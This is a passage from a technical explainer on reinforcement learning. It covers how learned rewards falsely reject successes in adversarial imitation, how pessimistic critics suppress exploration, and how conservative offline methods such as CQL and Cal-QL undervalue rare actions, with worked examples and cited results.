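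| Method | GoToLocal, 1/64 | GoToLocal, 1/8 | PickupLoc, 1/64 | PickupLoc, 1/8 | PutNextLocal, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 90.8 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 26.8 | 77.9 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 86.6 | 60.4 | 90.4 | 26.9 | 80.8 |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 66.7 | 93.1 |
| Fake conditioning with done detector | 98.9 | 99.7 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.6 |

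Filtering helped a lot everywhere, although it did not solve PutNextLocal even with all the demonstrations (97.4%). The problem also occurs with only one instruction. On a task where the agent always has to go to a red ball, filtering raised GAIL's success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

Oracle filtering removes bad labels, but it also adds a little information that ordinary GAIL lacks, because the discriminator now learns from episodes that the true reward has confirmed as failures. Some of the improvement could come from that information.

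The repair, *fake conditioning*, avoids this objection because it never uses the true reward. It takes an episode in which the agent was told to go to the yellow key and pairs it with a different instruction, such as going to the green ball. The new pair is almost certainly a failure, even if the agent reached the key. The discriminator trains on these pairs as negative examples and on the expert's episodes with their real instructions as positive ones.

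The agent can exploit this, because the discriminator is no longer trained on the agent's episodes paired with the instructions the agent was following. The discriminator may also learn to label a pair as fake whenever the instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, whatever the agent did. Żołna and colleagues therefore added rewards from other discriminators. One, the *done detector*, learns to distinguish complete expert demonstrations from unfinished ones. Another compares the agent's episodes with the expert's while ignoring the instruction, so its training again labels the agent's successes as negative.

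Exploitation was a real danger for one variant, which made its negative examples by pairing the expert's episodes with the wrong instructions, so its discriminator was never trained on the agent's episodes. With the full set of demonstrations for PutNextLocal, this variant succeeded only 53.1% of the time, far below ordinary GAIL. Adding the done detector raised its success rate to 99.6%. Adding the discriminator that ignores instructions had mixed results. On PutNextLocal with 1/64 of the demonstrations, it lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 59.4% when the negative examples came from the agent's episodes.

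Żołna and colleagues describe the gain in sample efficiency as at least an order of magnitude. The gain over behavioural cloning is eightfold, since fake conditioning with the done detector solved all three tasks with an eighth of the demonstrations. The gain over GAIL can't be calculated exactly because GAIL never solved them.

These results are averages of three runs in a simple, deterministic world. They also depend on a design choice unrelated to false negatives, which is that the "done" action ends the episode. When it no longer did, the repaired method's success rate on PutNextLocal dropped from 99.6% to 15.9%.

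### Treating the agent's attempts as unlabeled

Fake conditioning needs a task with many possible instructions. Xu and Denil proposed a remedy that works with a single goal. They treat the expert's demonstrations as successes and the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Learning a classifier from such data is called *positive-unlabeled learning*.

Let P be a set of successes, N a set of failures and U the agent's attempts. Write R¹ for the average loss on a set when the right answer is "success", and R⁰ for the average loss when the right answer is "failure". If η is the share of successes, the loss to minimise is

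R = ηR¹(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N).

Nobody has sorted out the failures, so R⁰(N) is unknown. But the agent's attempts are a mixture of the two kinds, which means that

R⁰(U) = ηR⁰(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N).

Rearranging gives (1 − η)R⁰(N) = R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P), and substituting this into the first formula gives

R = ηR¹(P) + [R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P)].

Every term now uses data that the designer has. The bracket penalises the discriminator for all the high scores it gives the agent, then subtracts the part of the penalty that comes from successes.

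The two discriminators from the earlier example show why this formula is not enough. With η at 0.5, the bracketed term for the discriminator that recognises lifts is 1.20 − 1.15 = 0.05, and its total loss is 0.11. For the one that recognises lighting, the bracketed term is 0.11 − 1.15, or about −1.05, and the total loss is −0.99. The lighting discriminator's loss is lower by 1.10, the same gap as under the ordinary GAIL loss.

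The negative bracket reveals the mistake. It stands for (1 − η)R⁰(N), and a loss of this kind cannot be below zero. Kiryo and colleagues, whose 2017 algorithm Xu and Denil adapted, therefore put a floor under it:

R̃ = ηR¹(P) + max(−β, R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P)),

where β is zero or a small allowance for noise. With β at zero, the advantage of recognising the lighting shrinks from 1.10 to 0.05. When the bracket falls below the floor, Xu and Denil's algorithm also takes a training step that pushes it back up, which raises the agent's scores relative to the expert's. (They print an expanded version for the logistic loss in which the expert and agent terms in the bracket appear to have changed places. The general formula is the one to implement.)

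The derivation assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's. That assumption fails if the lighting differs, and the floor can then only limit the resulting errors. The floor makes about a fraction η of the agent's attempts score like successes, but Xu and Denil acknowledge that the classifier determines which ones. They also keep η fixed, although the true share of successes rises as the agent improves.

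The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and two tasks for a simulated robot arm, lifting an object and stacking one cube on another. The discriminators took camera images as input. Walking and lifting had 50 expert demonstrations each, and stacking had 200. Each result is the mean of five trials.

On the walker, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL without safeguards overfitted from the start and the policy learned nothing. A stronger version, trained on randomly altered images, learned the task, but the unlabeled method learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the stronger GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The unlabeled method finished well ahead of it but short of the best possible performance.

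As training went on, GAIL's discriminator rejected more of the successful expert lifting demonstrations that Xu and Denil had held out of the training data, though it still accepted the ones it had trained on. The unlabeled method accepted 100% of both sets throughout, and both methods rejected nearly all of the held-out failures. GAIL's falling scores are direct evidence of false rejection, because the held-out demonstrations were successful and never changed. Scoring a fixed set of held-out successes during training also works as a check on other learned rewards.

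The unlabeled method also accepted more of the agent's attempts as the agent improved. The accepted share ended up close to η, which is less impressive than it looks because the loss pushes the share towards η.

In another test, the other objects in the tray had different shapes in the expert's recordings, which gave the discriminator an easy clue unrelated to lifting. The unlabeled method again did better than GAIL. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) later applied positive-unlabeled learning to a related problem, learning skills from a few expert demonstrations and general ones that are easier to collect.

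### What each repair assumes

| Repair | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Randomly alters brightness, colour, cropping and so on in the discriminator's images | The designer can guess the irrelevant clues, and the alterations leave the task visible |
| Limiting the discriminator | Restricts how sharply its output can vary, or how fast it learns | Irrelevant clues are harder to learn than the task itself |
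| Unlabeled treatment | Stops counting every agent attempt as a failure | The agent's successes look like the expert's, and the designer has a rough idea of their share |
| Fake conditioning | Creates failures by swapping instructions | The task has many goals, and one episode rarely satisfies two of them |

Some of these repairs work together. Xu and Denil also used augmentation in the unlabeled method, so its lead over the stronger GAIL was in addition to any gain from augmentation. Augmentation has to suit the task, though. Strong random colour changes would be a poor choice if the arm had to stack a red cube on a blue one.

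In the largest comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks with 11 demonstrations each. The best fix overall was spectral normalisation, which limits how much the discriminator's output can change when its input changes slightly. Dropout and weight decay, two ordinary techniques against overfitting, did almost as well. On the four easiest tasks, GAIL-style methods achieved excellent results without any such restriction. The positive-unlabeled loss beat spectral normalisation only on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

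The difference from Xu and Denil's results may come from the data. Orsini and colleagues gave their discriminators numerical readings such as joint positions, which contain fewer irrelevant clues than camera images. Human demonstrations reintroduce such clues because people pause to think. Their recordings also varied in length, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the agent could not have matched them exactly. The positive-unlabeled loss was also sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate and worked best when that rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A comparison that did not adjust the rate would make the loss look worse than it is.

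Limiting the discriminator too much leads to the opposite error. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial imitation to language models, a discriminator updated only once per policy update falls behind the policy, and its rewards become noisy and open to reward hacking. The paper's remedy includes updating the discriminator more often, while a designer trying to counter collapse would update it less often.

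Another approach keeps the discriminator and changes the formula that turns its output D into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for formulas that give the policy a more informative signal. A better formula can spread out scores that are close together, but it can't separate a success from a failure when both have the same D.

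A saturated discriminator may also not be the reason a policy fails to improve. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a large robot policy to put an object on a plate by imitating recordings of a stronger policy. The policy's initial success rate was 26.2%. Their first discriminator soon reached about 99.8% accuracy, and the policy did not improve. The policy still did not improve after they weakened the discriminator to between 70% and 80% accuracy.

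Raising the policy's own learning rate helped. With a later version of the discriminator, success stayed at 26.2% at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and reached 68.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the lower rate, even a policy trained without a discriminator, on the stronger policy's action scores, reached only 28.1%. The runs also differed in length and other settings, and they cover a single task, so they don't establish how much of the gain came from the learning rate. They do show that high discriminator accuracy is not enough to diagnose the fault.

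### Rewards that learn from real outcomes

A more direct fix is to record whether each of the agent's attempts worked and train on that. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a reward model on a robot policy's own attempts, each with a success or failure label at the end. The reward at any moment is the estimated probability that the attempt will succeed. Because the agent's successes are labelled as successes, its improvement no longer corrupts the training data. The drawback is that a person or a reliable check has to supply the labels.

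Success detectors use the same kind of label, and recent ones are accurate in familiar conditions. Chen reports that RoboJev has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2% on new recordings from the SO-101 robot arm. Chen has not yet tested it as a reward for training. Navasardyan and colleagues tested models on a harder problem, assembly tasks where success depends on physical contact. None exceeded 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

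The classifier's cut-off also affects how many successes it rejects. *PAKT* (2026) trains robots on four assembly tasks, including inserting pegs and memory modules, with a separate success classifier for each. The robot gets a reward of 1 only when the classifier's output is above 0.85, so a correct insertion that scores 0.8 earns nothing. A strict cut-off reduces false acceptances, but it also produces more false rejections if the classifier gives low probabilities to unfamiliar successes, as RoboJev did on new robots.

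Some common accuracy measures don't show how often a discriminator marks success as failure. *TOPReward* (2026), which extracts a success score from a vision-language model without further training, reports a ROC-AUC of 0.965 on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. That figure is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a fixed cut-off would then reject many more successes.

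Recent robotics papers also give plenty of attention to the opposite error, marking failure as success. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Robometer* (2026), the rival reward model RoboReward often gave the top score to a robot handling the wrong object. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies failures that a robot's own detector had passed as successes. It keeps only the episodes that the detector accepted, so its data cannot reveal false rejections, which someone could find only by reviewing the rejected attempts.

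## Critics that discourage exploration

A critic can steer a policy away from good actions even when every reward is right, because its predictions of future rewards can be wrong. Many widely used algorithms deliberately lower these predictions to prevent overestimation. This can stop an agent from trying actions it has little data on.

### How a critic learns from its own estimates

A critic could wait until an episode ends to learn what each action was worth. Most critics instead use their own estimate for the next step as a stand-in for everything that comes later. After the arm takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

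y = r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action. Suppose the arm closes its gripper, gets no reward yet, and the critic values the next movement at 0.8. With γ at 0.99, the target for closing the gripper is 0.792. If the 0.8 is wrong, nearly all of the error passes to the earlier step.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed that training a policy to favour actions with high estimated value makes the critic's estimates too high, even when the policy changes in small steps and never computes an exact maximum. On two simulated legged robots, the critic in DDPG, then a leading algorithm for robot control, gave estimates clearly above the returns the policy went on to earn.

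Their remedy in TD3, called *clipped double Q-learning*, puts the lower of two critics' estimates in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

If the critics value the next movement at 0.8 and 0.6, the target is calculated from the lower value and comes to 0.594. Both critics learn from this target. In an older method, double Q-learning, each critic learned from the other's estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this left some overestimation, because the critics shared their data and used each other's estimates. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), a popular algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions, uses the lower of two estimates in the same way.

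### How low the minimum goes

If the two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the minimum of their estimates is too low by s/√π on average, or about 0.56s. This is because the lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, and the average gap here is 2s/√π.

Both critics then learn from the lowered target, and the next update lowers it again. If nothing offsets this, the average error e settles where

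e = γ(e − 0.56s),

which gives e = −0.56sγ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is about −56s. If s is 0.1, the critics end up 5.6 too low.

Fujimoto and colleagues' argument that underestimates do not spread holds for an error on a single action, because the policy then avoids that action. But taking the minimum of the critics' estimates also lowers the value of the action the policy chooses, and the underestimation accumulates because the target passes that lower value back at every step.

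The real bias is usually smaller because the critics learn from the same data and targets, so their errors are correlated. With correlation ρ, each update lowers the estimate by s√((1 − ρ)/π). At ρ = 0.9 that is 0.18s, which accumulates to a bias of about −18s.

The policy's preference for overestimated actions also pushes estimates back up. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculated the combined effect for an agent that takes the minimum of N critics for each action and then picks the best of M actions. They assumed that all actions are equally good and that the critics' errors are independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ. The average bias in the target is then γτ(1 − 2t), where

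t = M! / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N) ⋯ (1 + 1/N)].

This table gives the bias as a multiple of γτ:

| Critics (N) | 1 action | 2 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.78 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

With two critics, the value estimate is therefore slightly too low for two actions but still too high for eight. In Maxmin Q-learning, the designer can choose the number of critics, N, so that the overestimation and underestimation nearly cancel. The table keeps τ fixed, but Maxmin Q-learning divides the data among the critics, so each critic's errors grow as N increases.

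If a critic underestimates every action by the same amount, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, unless one of them ends the episode. The target for that action includes no estimate of later value that could be too low, so the action looks better by comparison.

The ranking can also change when the critics' estimates differ more for some actions than for others. Suppose a familiar grip is worth 0.80 and an unfamiliar one is worth 0.90, and the critics' independent errors have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.30 respectively. The minimum averages 0.79 for the familiar grip and 0.73 for the unfamiliar one, so the arm will tend to use the worse grip. Fujimoto and colleagues noticed that the minimum gives higher values to states where the estimates vary little, and counted this as a benefit because it makes policy changes safer.

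### Pessimistic underexploration

In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) described a drawback of the same preference, which they called *pessimistic underexploration*. Critics tend to disagree most about actions that the agent has rarely tried. Taking the minimum of their estimates lowers the values of those actions most, so the policy avoids them and the agent never collects the experience that would settle the disagreement. This resembles the hot stove effect but does not need an unlucky first trial, because the algorithm itself lowers the action's estimate.

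The problem can be worse when actions form a continuous range, such as all possible gripper widths. SAC's policy samples actions around a preferred one, and the range it samples from narrows as it approaches a peak in the lower estimate. If the peak is an error, only actions far from it can reveal that, and the agent now rarely tries them. SAC's reward for variety keeps the range from shrinking to nothing, but does not direct the agent towards actions whose value is uncertain.

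Ciosek and colleagues offer little direct evidence that this happens in practice. They plotted SAC's lower estimate and policy in six randomly chosen states from training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and identified the problem in one of them. The plots don't include the true values, so they don't show whether the peak in the lower estimate was false.

The Optimistic Actor-Critic algorithm uses different estimates for exploring and learning. To explore, the agent shifts its actions towards those with a high optimistic estimate, which is the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement. A limit on the shift keeps the agent close to its learned policy. The critics still learn from the minimum of their estimates. An optimistic estimate that is too high can therefore lead the agent to try some poor actions, but it is never used to compute the critics' targets.

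On Humanoid, the most difficult task Ciosek and colleagues tested, the algorithm reached a return of 5,033, about 10% more than SAC's 4,586. It did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and no better on Walker. When they based the shift on the pessimistic estimate instead, performance fell on Humanoid and changed little or not at all on the other tasks.

These results support exploring with one estimate and learning from another. They do not show that less pessimism is better in general. The tuned version trained its policy on the critics' mean minus 3.65 times their disagreement, which is much more pessimistic than the minimum, though the search did not consider anything less pessimistic than the minimum.

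### Tasks where optimism helps

Lan and colleagues built a small decision problem in which a single number, μ, determines whether overestimation or underestimation is more useful. The agent can go right, which ends the episode with no reward, or left, to a second state where each of eight actions gives a reward of μ plus random noise between −1 and 1. It should go left if μ is positive and right if μ is negative.

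Lan and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning, which tends to overestimate, with double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate. When μ was positive, Q-learning found the better choice fastest and double Q-learning settled on the worse one. Both found the better choice when μ was negative, but double Q-learning did so faster. Overestimation drew the agent towards the noisy state, which helped if that state was good and otherwise only slowed learning. The results are averages over 5,000 runs. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper gives μ as ±1 in the text and ±0.1 in a caption.

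Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning*, found the same reversal in a version with continuous actions. They then replaced TD3's minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum and trained it on standard simulated robots. The minimum gave the highest returns and the maximum the lowest on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, while the opposite held on Reacher and Swimmer. This may be partly because a fall normally ends the episode in the first four tasks but not in the other two.

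Taking the minimum of two critics can also hurt in video games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. In *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a version of SAC on the Atari games Frostbite and MsPacman. The agent scored much better with a single critic, which overestimated the true values, than with the minimum of two, which underestimated them. This result does not show how often the minimum hurts, because Zhou and colleagues ran each version only three times and were looking for cases that would expose the algorithm's weaknesses. Their remedy averages two critics and limits how far an estimate can move.

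### Other ways to prevent overestimation

Whether an agent needs the minimum also depends on what else keeps the critic's estimates under control. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated tasks. The versions combined three methods for adjusting a critic's pessimism with general techniques for stabilising neural networks.

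Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than the minimum did. Adding a pessimism method to versions that already had a stabilising technique often lowered performance. The minimum helped on locomotion tasks, such as walking and running, but considerably harmed performance on tasks where a robot arm handles objects. High overestimation still went with low returns on most tasks, so overestimation is a real problem even where the minimum is a poor way to address it.

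Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, used stabilised critics about seven times the usual size and replaced the minimum of the critics' estimates with the mean. Restoring the minimum was one of the most damaging changes they tried. Optimism helped most early in training and with smaller critics.

Replacing the minimum with the mean was safe for some networks but not others. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, the plain design had an average estimate of 120,000 and a final return of 167. The stabilised design had an average estimate of 58 and a final return of 764.

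Researchers publishing in 2025 and 2026 have not settled on one practice. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) describes an agent with five critics that draws two at random for each estimate. It did slightly better than an agent with an ordinary pair of critics on two of the harder tasks, and both worked fairly well overall.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FastDSAC* that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates is often too weak a correction for humanoid robots. With more than 20 action dimensions, a critic often has to score actions unlike any in its training data, and it can make large errors on them. Their algorithm keeps the minimum and adds critics that predict a range of returns. Where the range is wide, each update changes the estimate less. On two difficult tasks, the algorithm's final returns were 1.8 and 3.5 times those of a leading TD3 variant.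 It also explores differently, so the critics may account for only part of the gain.

### Adjusting the pessimism

The minimum is one setting of a more general formula:

Q_β = (mean of the critics) − β × (standard deviation of the critics).

With two critics, β = 1 gives the minimum, β = 0 gives the mean and β = −1 gives the maximum. For example, estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so β = 1 gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

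Values of β from different papers are not always comparable. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 instead of N. For the same two estimates, this standard deviation is 0.14, so β must be 0.71 to give the minimum.

The best β depends on the task, so several methods tune it during training. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) chooses among a few values and favours those that lead to high returns. Turcato and colleagues' method does the same with only two choices, the minimum and the maximum, and it quickly found the better one in their small decision problem. These methods select β using returns, which are what the designer cares about, but returns are noisy. The critics have also learned under earlier values of β, so a good episode may have little to do with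 the current value.

Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) instead estimates the critic's error and adjusts β to correct it. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also makes the policy more optimistic at first, by training it with a lower β that gradually returns to normal. The agent explores uncertain actions early on, and its final policy isn't biased towards them. But this can't help the agent explore parts of the task that it reaches only after the optimism has faded. In Nauman and colleagues' comparison of 64 versions, GPL was the least robust method, while TOP did well on the locomotion benchmark.

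Li and colleagues train a family of policies, each with its own value of β. They use the less pessimistic ones to explore and keep whichever policy scores best in test episodes. This takes extra testing, and the optimizer's curse makes the chosen policy's test score slightly too high on average.

Each of these methods still applies the same β to every state and action at any one time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single constant is unlikely to suit them all. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, proves a condition that makes the difficulty concrete. A penalty of β times the spread σ prevents overestimation if

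β ≥ σ_max / (2α̃),

where σ_max is the largest spread anywhere in the task and α̃ is smaller the more strongly the policy exploits the critic. If the spread is 0.4 in one corner of the task and 0.1 elsewhere, a β that meets this condition is four times what most of the task needs.

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that too much pessimism suppresses exploration. They make the penalty random, so an uncertain action's value is sometimes reduced only slightly. But the penalty is never negative, so uncertain actions still lose value on average, and the designer still has to choose the penalty's typical size.

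Disagreement between critics marks actions that the agent has not tried enough, and Özalp argues that the agent should try them more instead of avoiding them. Özalp's own algorithm therefore uses a single critic that predicts how much an action's value varies because of randomness in the next step, and it lowers its estimate of the action's value in proportion to that variation.

More experience does not remove this penalty, because some actions have random outcomes however often the agent tries them. In Lan and colleagues' decision problem, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58. If μ is 0.1 and β is above about 0.17, even a critic that has learned the outcomes perfectly scores going left below going right. Özalp acknowledges that the algorithm makes agents risk-averse.

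## Offline reinforcement learning that is too cautious

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, such as a robot's old logs or a hospital's treatment records. Designers use it where experiments are expensive or dangerous. The agent gathers no new experience during training, so unlike an agent that explores, it can't retry an action it undervalued. Most offline methods deliberately undervalue actions that are rare in the recordings. This guards against disastrous choices, but it can also keep the policy close to mediocre recorded behaviour, and it can make the policy temporarily worse when the agent starts gathering new experience.

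### Why fixed data calls for pessimism

In offline learning, the critic trains only on recorded actions, but its target for each one includes the estimated value of whatever the new policy would do next. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this mismatch leads to overestimation. Suppose a robot arm's recorded lifts all used a grip between 4 and 6 centimetres wide. The critic will still output a value for a 9-centimetre grip, and that value could be badly wrong because no recording covers it. If it is too high, training moves the policy towards the 9-centimetre grip, and the error spreads to earlier steps through the targets. With practice, the arm would drop the object and the critic would lower its estimate, but in offline learning the error remains until the arm is deployed.

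When an agent explores, its underestimates last longer than its overestimates. In offline training, the agent gets no new experience to correct either error, and training steers the policy towards actions whose value is overestimated.

Clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two critics' estimates, is far too weak to correct overestimation in offline learning. Kumar and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the returns that policies earned on three datasets from the simulated robot Hopper. The minimum of two critics overestimated returns by at least 3.7 million, and by 26 trillion on one dataset. A good Hopper policy earns roughly 3 per step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99 the true value is a few hundred at most. Even the minimum of 20 critics was too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000.

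### Pessimistic value iteration

A more principled remedy subtracts a penalty that reflects how little the data reveals about each action. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which Jin, Yang and Wang analysed in 2021. At iteration k, the new estimate is

Q̂ₖ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ · Ê[max Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′)] − Γ(s, a),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, Ê is an average over the next states that the data suggests, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The penalty Γ has to be large enough that the result is very probably below the true value. It usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If Γ is 1/√n, a grip with 10,000 recorded examples loses 0.01 and a grip with four examples loses 0.5.

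A single decision shows what this achieves. Suppose each estimate is within Γ of the true value before the penalty. The penalised estimate L(a) then lies between Q(a) − 2Γ(a) and Q(a). If â is the action with the highest L and a* is the best action, then

Q(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, however uncertain the other actions are. With many steps, similar terms add up along the path the best policy would take, so the data has to cover only what that policy does. This condition is called partial coverage, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs data on what every possible policy might do.

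The guarantee is weak when the best action is rare in the data. If the best grip has 10,000 examples, the arm loses at most 0.02. If it has four, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee when rewards run from 0 to 1. The guarantee also doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. A much larger Γ would still keep every estimate below its true value, but would allow a larger loss.

In practice, Γ tends to be too large. Zhu and colleagues point out that each iteration builds on the last, so the estimates must stay below the true values in every iteration at once. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of iterations. For a 5% error rate over 100 iterations, this raises the penalty from 1.64 standard errors to 3.29, which doubles the underestimation.

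### How conservative Q-learning lowers values

Neural networks rarely give uncertainty estimates good enough for this procedure. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), does without them. The simplest version trains the critic to minimise

α · E_μ[Q(s, a)] + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

The first term lowers the critic's estimates for actions drawn from a distribution μ, normally the current policy, and α sets the strength of this effect. The second term is ordinary critic training, which moves the estimate for each recorded action towards its target y and so works against the first term for those actions.

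If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact result:

Q(s, a) = y − α · μ(a|s) / π_data(a|s),

where π_data(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose α is 1 and the current policy uses a certain grip half the time, but only 2% of the recorded lifts used it. Each update, or *backup*, then takes 0.5/0.02 = 25 off that grip's value. The other grip, which makes up the remaining 98% of the data, loses 0.5/0.98 = 0.51. If the rare grip is really better by 5, it now looks worse by 19.49.

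The simplest version also lowers values when there is no reason for caution. If the policy copies the data exactly, every ratio is 1, so each backup subtracts α from the value of every action. Later backups carry this penalty to earlier steps, and with γ at 0.99 the total approaches 100α. Because the penalty is constant at each step, it can also make ending an episode early seem better than continuing.

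The corrected version adds a term, −α · E_data[Q(s, a)], that pushes recorded actions back up. The result becomes

Q(s, a) = y − α · (μ(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1).

| | Common grip (98% of data) | Rare grip (2% of data) | Rare grip's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Simplest CQL | 9.49 | −10 | −19.49 |
| Corrected CQL | 10.49 | −9 | −19.49 |

The correction raises the estimates for both grips by 1, so the rare grip remains just as far below the common one. It does remove the accumulated loss, because a policy that copies the data now has no penalty, but it also weakens the guarantee. The simplest version keeps every action's estimate below its true value if α is large enough, while the corrected version does this only for the average over the policy's actions. In the table, the common grip's estimate is now 0.49 too high.

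Kumar and colleagues' practical version weights each action in μ by exp(Q), so it lowers estimates most strongly for the actions with the highest current estimates. On the three Hopper datasets, its estimates were 43, 11 and 7 below the true values, compared with 151, 23 and 157 below for the simplest version.

### Staying close to mediocre data

Kumar and colleagues prove that choosing the policy with the highest corrected estimate amounts to maximising

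(return estimated from the data) − α/(1 − γ) · E[D],

where D = Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1) measures how far the policy departs from the data. For two grips, D works out at (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where q is the better grip's share of the data and p is its share in the new policy. Suppose the arm faces the same choice at every step, the better grip earns 5 more each time, and α is 1. The best value of p is then q + 2.5q(1 − q), up to a limit of 1.

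| Better grip's share of the data | Its share in the new policy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% |

The advantage is 5 in every row, but the policy makes full use of it only when the recordings already use the better grip often. If the people who made the recordings mostly used the worse grip, the new policy will too.

This penalty depends on an action's share of the data, whereas a penalty like Γ depends on the number of examples. In a million recorded lifts, 2% is 20,000 examples, which would normally be plenty to establish the rare grip's advantage. But at a fixed α, the penalty lowers the grip's score as much as it would if the dataset held only fifty lifts and one of them used that grip. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the dataset grows, so a designer with more data can choose a smaller one. However, a small α may penalise poorly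 known actions too little.

CQL's caution does little harm when the data include some good behaviour. D4RL is a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, scored so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. On a Hopper dataset that mixes random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1. On recordings from a single mediocre policy, CQL scored about the same as the best earlier methods for two robots out of three. On one simulated hand task, where some of the recordings came from a policy trained to copy people, CQL's best variant scored 40.3 and simple copying scored 56.9.

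The amount of data mattered too. Kumar and colleagues trained agents on recordings from five Atari games. CQL beat both rival methods on every game when trained on 1% of the recordings, but with 10% it scored lower than one of them on Seaquest and Asterix.

### Unlearning when online training begins

Many designers use offline learning as a first stage and then let the agent practise. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found that a policy trained with CQL often gets worse when practice begins. They tested a simulated arm that used camera images to pick up an object, with another object present as a distraction. After offline training, CQL and three other methods all scored about 0.5 out of 1. CQL's score then fell sharply and took a lot of practice to recover. The other three methods didn't collapse, but they improved slowly.

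The score fell because the critic's values were far below the true returns after offline training. This had done no visible harm while the good actions still ranked highest, but practice corrected some values before others. Suppose a good grip is worth 0.8 and a clumsy one 0.3, and the critic puts both near 0.1, with the good one slightly ahead. After the arm tries the clumsy grip a few times, the critic's estimate for that grip rises towards 0.3. The clumsy grip now ranks higher, so training moves the policy towards it. In Nakamoto and colleagues' test, the score recovered while the critic's values were rising to their true range.

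Removing the pessimism when practice starts isn't a reliable fix. Nakamoto and colleagues also tried offline training with CQL followed by practice with ordinary SAC. Across 11 tasks, the average score fell from 42 to 29 out of 100. In one simulated kitchen, the score fell from 71 to 0. On the two medium-sized mazes, however, it rose to 98.

### A floor under the estimates

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, limits how far the critic's values can fall. It replaces the quantity that CQL pushes down, E_π[Q(s, a)], with

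E_π[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))],

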